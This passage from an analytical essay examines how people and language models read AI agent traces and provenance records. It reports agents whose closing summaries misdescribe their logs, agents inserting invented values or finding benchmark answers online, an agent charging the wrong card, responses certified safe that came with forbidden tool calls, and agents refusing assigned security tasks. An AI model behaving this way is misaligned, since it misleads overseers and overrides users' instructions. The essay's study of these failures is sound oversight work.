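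Names are also lost inside a model call. A harness can give every tool output a permanent identifier, but the new text the model writes need not include any of those identifiers. Exact values are a partial exception. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that tool outputs contain file paths, identifiers and checksums that later actions may need character for character. If a 64-character checksum first appears in output 12 and then in call 37, the checksum in the call almost certainly came from output 12 or from a later output that repeated it. This match is strong evidence of a dependency, and finding it doesn't require re-running anything. A conclusion the model states in its own words leaves no such evidence.

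## Reading the lineage of AI agents

Most organisations that build AI agents appear to record traces, and researchers have corrected published results by reading such traces. It is harder to tell whether people read agent traces more often than scientists read workflow provenance, because the figures come from surveys and interviews. As with Taverna, the available evidence does not include logs of who opened which records.

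### Who records traces and who looks at them

LangChain, which makes software for building AI agents and sells a tracing product, ran a public survey for two weeks in late 2025 and received 1,340 responses. According to its report, *State of Agent Engineering*, 89% of organisations had some form of "observability", the industry's term for tools that show what running software is doing. About 62% could inspect an AI agent's individual steps and tool calls, as could 71.5% of those with AI agents in production. Users of tracing tools were probably more likely to answer a tracing vendor's survey, and 63% of respondents worked in technology. Recording would still be common even if the true figures were much lower.

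The survey measured how many organisations could inspect a trace, but not how many did. It also found that 29.5% did not evaluate their AI agents. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 18.5% had observability tools but did no evaluation. Some of them may have opened traces only when something broke.

Another vendor of monitoring software, Dynatrace, reports that 44% manually review the messages that AI agents send to each other. This figure comes closer to measuring reading, but it doesn't cover how often people review messages or how many they read. Dynatrace calls manual review a scaling limitation, a claim that also helps it sell its products.

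*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that people mostly check results. The study drew on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had systems in production or pilot use. Only 31 answered the question about evaluation, which allowed more than one answer. Of those 31, 74% relied on people to check the AI agent's work, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. An engineer who approves or rejects a proposed repair may never need to open the trace behind it.

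Pan and colleagues found that 68% of these AI agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in. If each model call reads all the earlier outputs, the lineage graph has 45 links for ten calls and 1,225 for 50. A person can read ten outputs in order without a lineage graph.

### What developers read instead

A programming agent left to work alone usually finishes with a message describing what it did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared these messages with the logs of 5,851 real sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The messages referred to about one action in eleven. A language model asked to reconstruct the types of action from the message alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

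Sessions that used tools averaged 65 tool calls, so a typical message would account for about six of them. Leaving out the rest is often sensible, because few developers want to hear about every file the agent opened. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its message tended to resemble the plan instead of the log, so the message may be least reliable when something unexpected has happened.

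Several small studies together suggest that even people with a technical background and a reason to read agent traces find them hard to use. In interviews for *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 12 experienced users of programming agents complained that traces often described actions without evidence they could check. The agents reported errors but rarely explained the causes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite similar findings from earlier research. In three user studies, participants found basic traces cumbersome to check, and an interface designed to help them find errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy. Seventeen developers in another study mostly made spot checks.

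### How reading traces changed a leaderboard

People who evaluate AI agents have a stronger reason to read traces, because a wrong score can look right. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 read 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks through a tool called Docent.

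The researchers wrote a set of questions for each benchmark and refined them until the conditions were precise. One question was whether an agent had failed at the same action on a web page at least twice in a row without trying anything different. The model flagged the transcripts that matched, and the researchers compared how often each flag appeared in successful and failed runs.

This reading led Kapoor and colleagues to exclude one entire set of results, on which they had already spent about $1,000. The results came from an agent included in the official software for TAU-bench Airline, which tests whether an AI agent can handle a simulated airline's customers. The agent's prompt contained worked examples, and some of them were questions from the test itself.

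Other findings changed what the scores meant. Some agents asked to reproduce published research put invented values into the code instead. In eight cases, agents on a web-search benchmark came across the correct answers online, though they did not always use them. An airline agent charged a booking to the wrong credit card, which is much worse than declining to answer, although both might score zero. On three benchmarks, problems in the agent's environment, such as a crashing browser, had interfered in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

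Most of these discoveries required searching within one run, without following a long chain of dependencies. The leaked test questions came closer to a lineage problem, because someone also had to establish where the examples in the transcripts came from.

### A second reading of the same traces

The leaderboard's traces were public, and a later reader found errors that the first analysis had missed. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated results from the stored records without running an agent or calling a model:

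| What the leaderboard reported | What the records revealed | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose agent was 13 points behind a specialised one on airline tasks | The grader had checked 51% of the general agent's conversations and 98% of the specialised agent's | The overall gap closed to a tie |
| The cost of each run | The software had added up two records of the same model call | Exactly double in 70 of 134 runs |
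| The actions each agent took | The list also contained the grader's actions | 68% of 2,334 airline records |

The airline benchmark scores a conversation only when it formally ends. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and stopped without formally ending the conversation, so the grader never ran and the software recorded a failure. When Liu graded these ungraded conversations under the benchmark's rule, the agent's accuracy rose from 30% to 43%.

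Part of that gain reflects generous scoring, because on some tasks the correct solution leaves the airline's database unchanged and an agent can pass by doing nothing. The comparison was still fair, since the same rule had applied to the specialised agent. On tasks that did require a change, the general agent's accuracy rose from 28% to 33%, and all 23 newly passed conversations contained the right change.

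The mixed-up actions are strictly a provenance error. The grader ran the correct solution in the same simulated airline to work out the right result, and this added the grader's actions to the agent's list. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the list showed the complete solution. If the software had attributed each action to the agent or the grader, as PROV allows, readers could have told them apart.

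The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced all three errors and posted warnings within five weeks of Liu's report, but left the archived figures unchanged. Kapoor and colleagues had removed duplicate logging records before their own analysis, but the duplicates still affected the cost figures. Even careful readers can miss an error in a trace if they are looking for something else.

Researchers can also use old runs to study questions that the people who recorded them never asked. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) analysed four partial public releases. In one, from a safety test called GAP, 20.6% of the responses certified as safe came with forbidden tool calls. In another, a set of automated theorem-proving logs, longer searches were associated with fewer successful proofs.

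Masters and colleagues also examined 50 popular software repositories for training or evaluating models and agents. None reported, alongside the main score, how many runs had failed, crashed or been skipped. A reader who wants that number has to look for it in the run records, if anyone kept them.

This is stronger evidence that reading traces was useful than any available for Taverna's saved traces, because the reading changed published results. But the readers were researchers whose work was to test AI agents, so it does not show that people who rely on an agent's output read its trace.

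### Turning a question into a query

A language model can help someone who has a question but does not know a query language. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance*, built an AI agent for this purpose and added it to Flowcept, the recorder behind PROV-AGENT. It answers a question about a running workflow in four steps:

1. As provenance arrives, a program keeps a list of each step's inputs and outputs, with their data types and a few sample values.
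2. When a user asks a question, the program sends it to the model with this list, some example queries and a set of guidelines. One guideline names the field to use for start times.
3. The model writes a short query in Python.
4. The program runs the query on recent records and displays the answer together with the code.

The model receives a description of the records instead of the full records, which could be too large for its context. The prompt therefore doesn't get longer when a run executes one step a million times instead of ten.

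Souza and colleagues tested this with 20 questions about a small artificial workflow. People wrote a correct query for each question, and language models scored the AI agent's queries against them from 0 to 1. GPT-4's average score depended heavily on what it received with the question:

| Information sent with the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| Basic instructions only | 0.06 |
| Instructions, examples and the list of fields | 0.56 |
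| Instructions, examples and guidelines | 0.92 |
| All of these, with sample values | 0.97 |

The high scores owed a lot to the developers, who had revised the guidelines by hand as they tested the AI agent on different kinds of question, until they were satisfied with its performance. A score of 0.97 is therefore probably too optimistic for unfamiliar questions. As a judge, Claude Opus 4 gave its own queries 0.94 and GPT-4's 0.91, while GPT-4 rated the two sets almost equally.

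In a harder trial, a real chemistry workflow on the Frontier supercomputer calculated the energy needed to break each bond in an ethanol molecule. A scientist asked ten questions while it ran. The researchers themselves judged six answers right, two right except for a wrong unit or unclear labels, and two wrong.

One wrong answer gave the original molecule, ethanol, 81 atoms instead of 9. Ethanol has eight bonds, and breaking any one produces two fragments with a total of nine atoms. The query had evidently added up the atoms in the original molecule and all the fragments (9 + 8 × 9 = 81). A chemist would notice this mistake immediately but might not notice a wrong bond energy, and displaying the code helps only users who can read it.

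All ten questions were about values in the records, and none required tracing a result back through several steps. Flowcept's AI agent searched recent records as a table, and Souza and colleagues wrote that tracing long chains in a stored database would need significant further work. The trial therefore did not cover questions like query 1 of the first Provenance Challenge, which was to find the full history of Atlas X Graphic. Current models are much stronger than those tested and would probably write better queries, including recursive ones, but they would still need a database that contained the links.

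### Letting a model read the trace

A language model can also read a trace directly, as GPT-5 did for the leaderboard. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, explains when this is useful. In its main example, AI agents scored worse than expected on computer-security challenges. The researchers read some transcripts and found that the agents had sometimes refused to continue because a step seemed too dangerous. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed refusals that were worded differently, so the researchers asked a language model to classify whole transcripts.

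According to Dubois and colleagues, model readers sometimes start performing the task in the transcript instead of assessing it, overlook details in long texts, or report content that isn't there. They may also favour longer answers or answers from similar models. The guide recommends splitting long transcripts, making the reader cite the relevant lines, and comparing several models. People should then label a sample by hand, including transcripts that the model did not flag, and repeat this check whenever they change the model.

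Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of GPT-5's flags for three of their questions. The flags were correct in 87% of 49 cases in the first sample, 94% of 36 in the second and all 31 in the third. The researchers did not measure how many problems GPT-5 had missed, because this would have meant reading many long transcripts that it had not flagged. Some of the problems they counted may therefore be more common than they reported.

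Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a model a task closer to a lineage query. It had to decide whether the log supported a claim in an agent's closing message, which meant connecting the claim to the action behind it. They compared 99 of its decisions with hand coding:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

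The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, agreed with the hand coding in only 55 cases. It accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the hand coding rejected, so a developer who trusted it would have believed many unsupported statements. A larger model might have done better, but the researchers discovered how badly this one had done only by checking its decisions by hand. They therefore drew no conclusions from those decisions. Their estimate that messages mention one action in eleven is best treated as approximate, because it uses some of the same model's matches between claims and actions.

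Sometimes the lineage is also read by a program. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), one AI agent reads the traces of a programming agent and reports why each task succeeded or failed. A second AI agent uses the reports to improve the programming agent's harness. The original traces stay available as files, so the second agent can check a report before acting on it. Rosen and Rosen's system also consults its lineage graph automatically to decide which steps to re-run.

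### The causes of disuse that remain

Language models remove much of the difficulty of query languages. Alper's imaginary astronomer, who wanted every Taverna result for the galaxy M31, could have asked for them in English. Models can also reduce clutter by leaving out format conversions and temporary copies, and unlike a fixed summary, they can change what they leave out to suit the question. Someone investigating a conversion error can ask to see the conversions.

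Links that nobody recorded remain missing. If a trace contains a web page's address but not its text, no reader can recover what the page contained on the day of the run. A language model may make such gaps harder to notice by offering a plausible guess where a database query would return an empty list.

The problem of vague influence is only partly solved. In the example with 50 model calls, a model could compare the texts and suggest that call 37 took a figure from output 12. That suggestion would be more useful than a graph linking every pair of calls, but it would still be a judgement about the trace. Given the poor result on 99 claims, it would need checking, for example by repeating call 37 without output 12.

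Being able to query lineage in English instead of SQL does not give scientists a reason to query it when they are already satisfied with a result. Souza and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but not how often scientists returned with questions of their own. An organisation can now run the same question across thousands of traces without paying people to read them all, but somebody still has to choose the question, check a sample of the answers and act on them.

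### Legal duties to keep logs

Laws can require AI systems to keep traces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. An AI agent that edits code would not normally count as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research.

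The Act's duties for most high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. There is little evidence so far of how organisations comply.

The Act is more specific than the American mandates that Chapman and Rosenthal criticised. It states what the logs are for, sets a minimum storage period and imposes fines for violations. Users of high-risk systems must also monitor how the systems operate, which gives them some reason to look at the logs. For most systems, however, the Act does not list the events to record or require links between inputs and outputs. An organisation might still formally comply by storing six months of timestamps and error codes that explain very little.

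The rules for identifying people remotely, for example by their faces, are more precise. The logs must include the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. An investigator could use such a record to trace a false match to an image and database, if the organisation still had the record. Keeping logs for six months may be too short for errors that emerge slowly. Researchers published their analysis of the undocumented 2007 change to the Antarctic sea-ice data seven years later.
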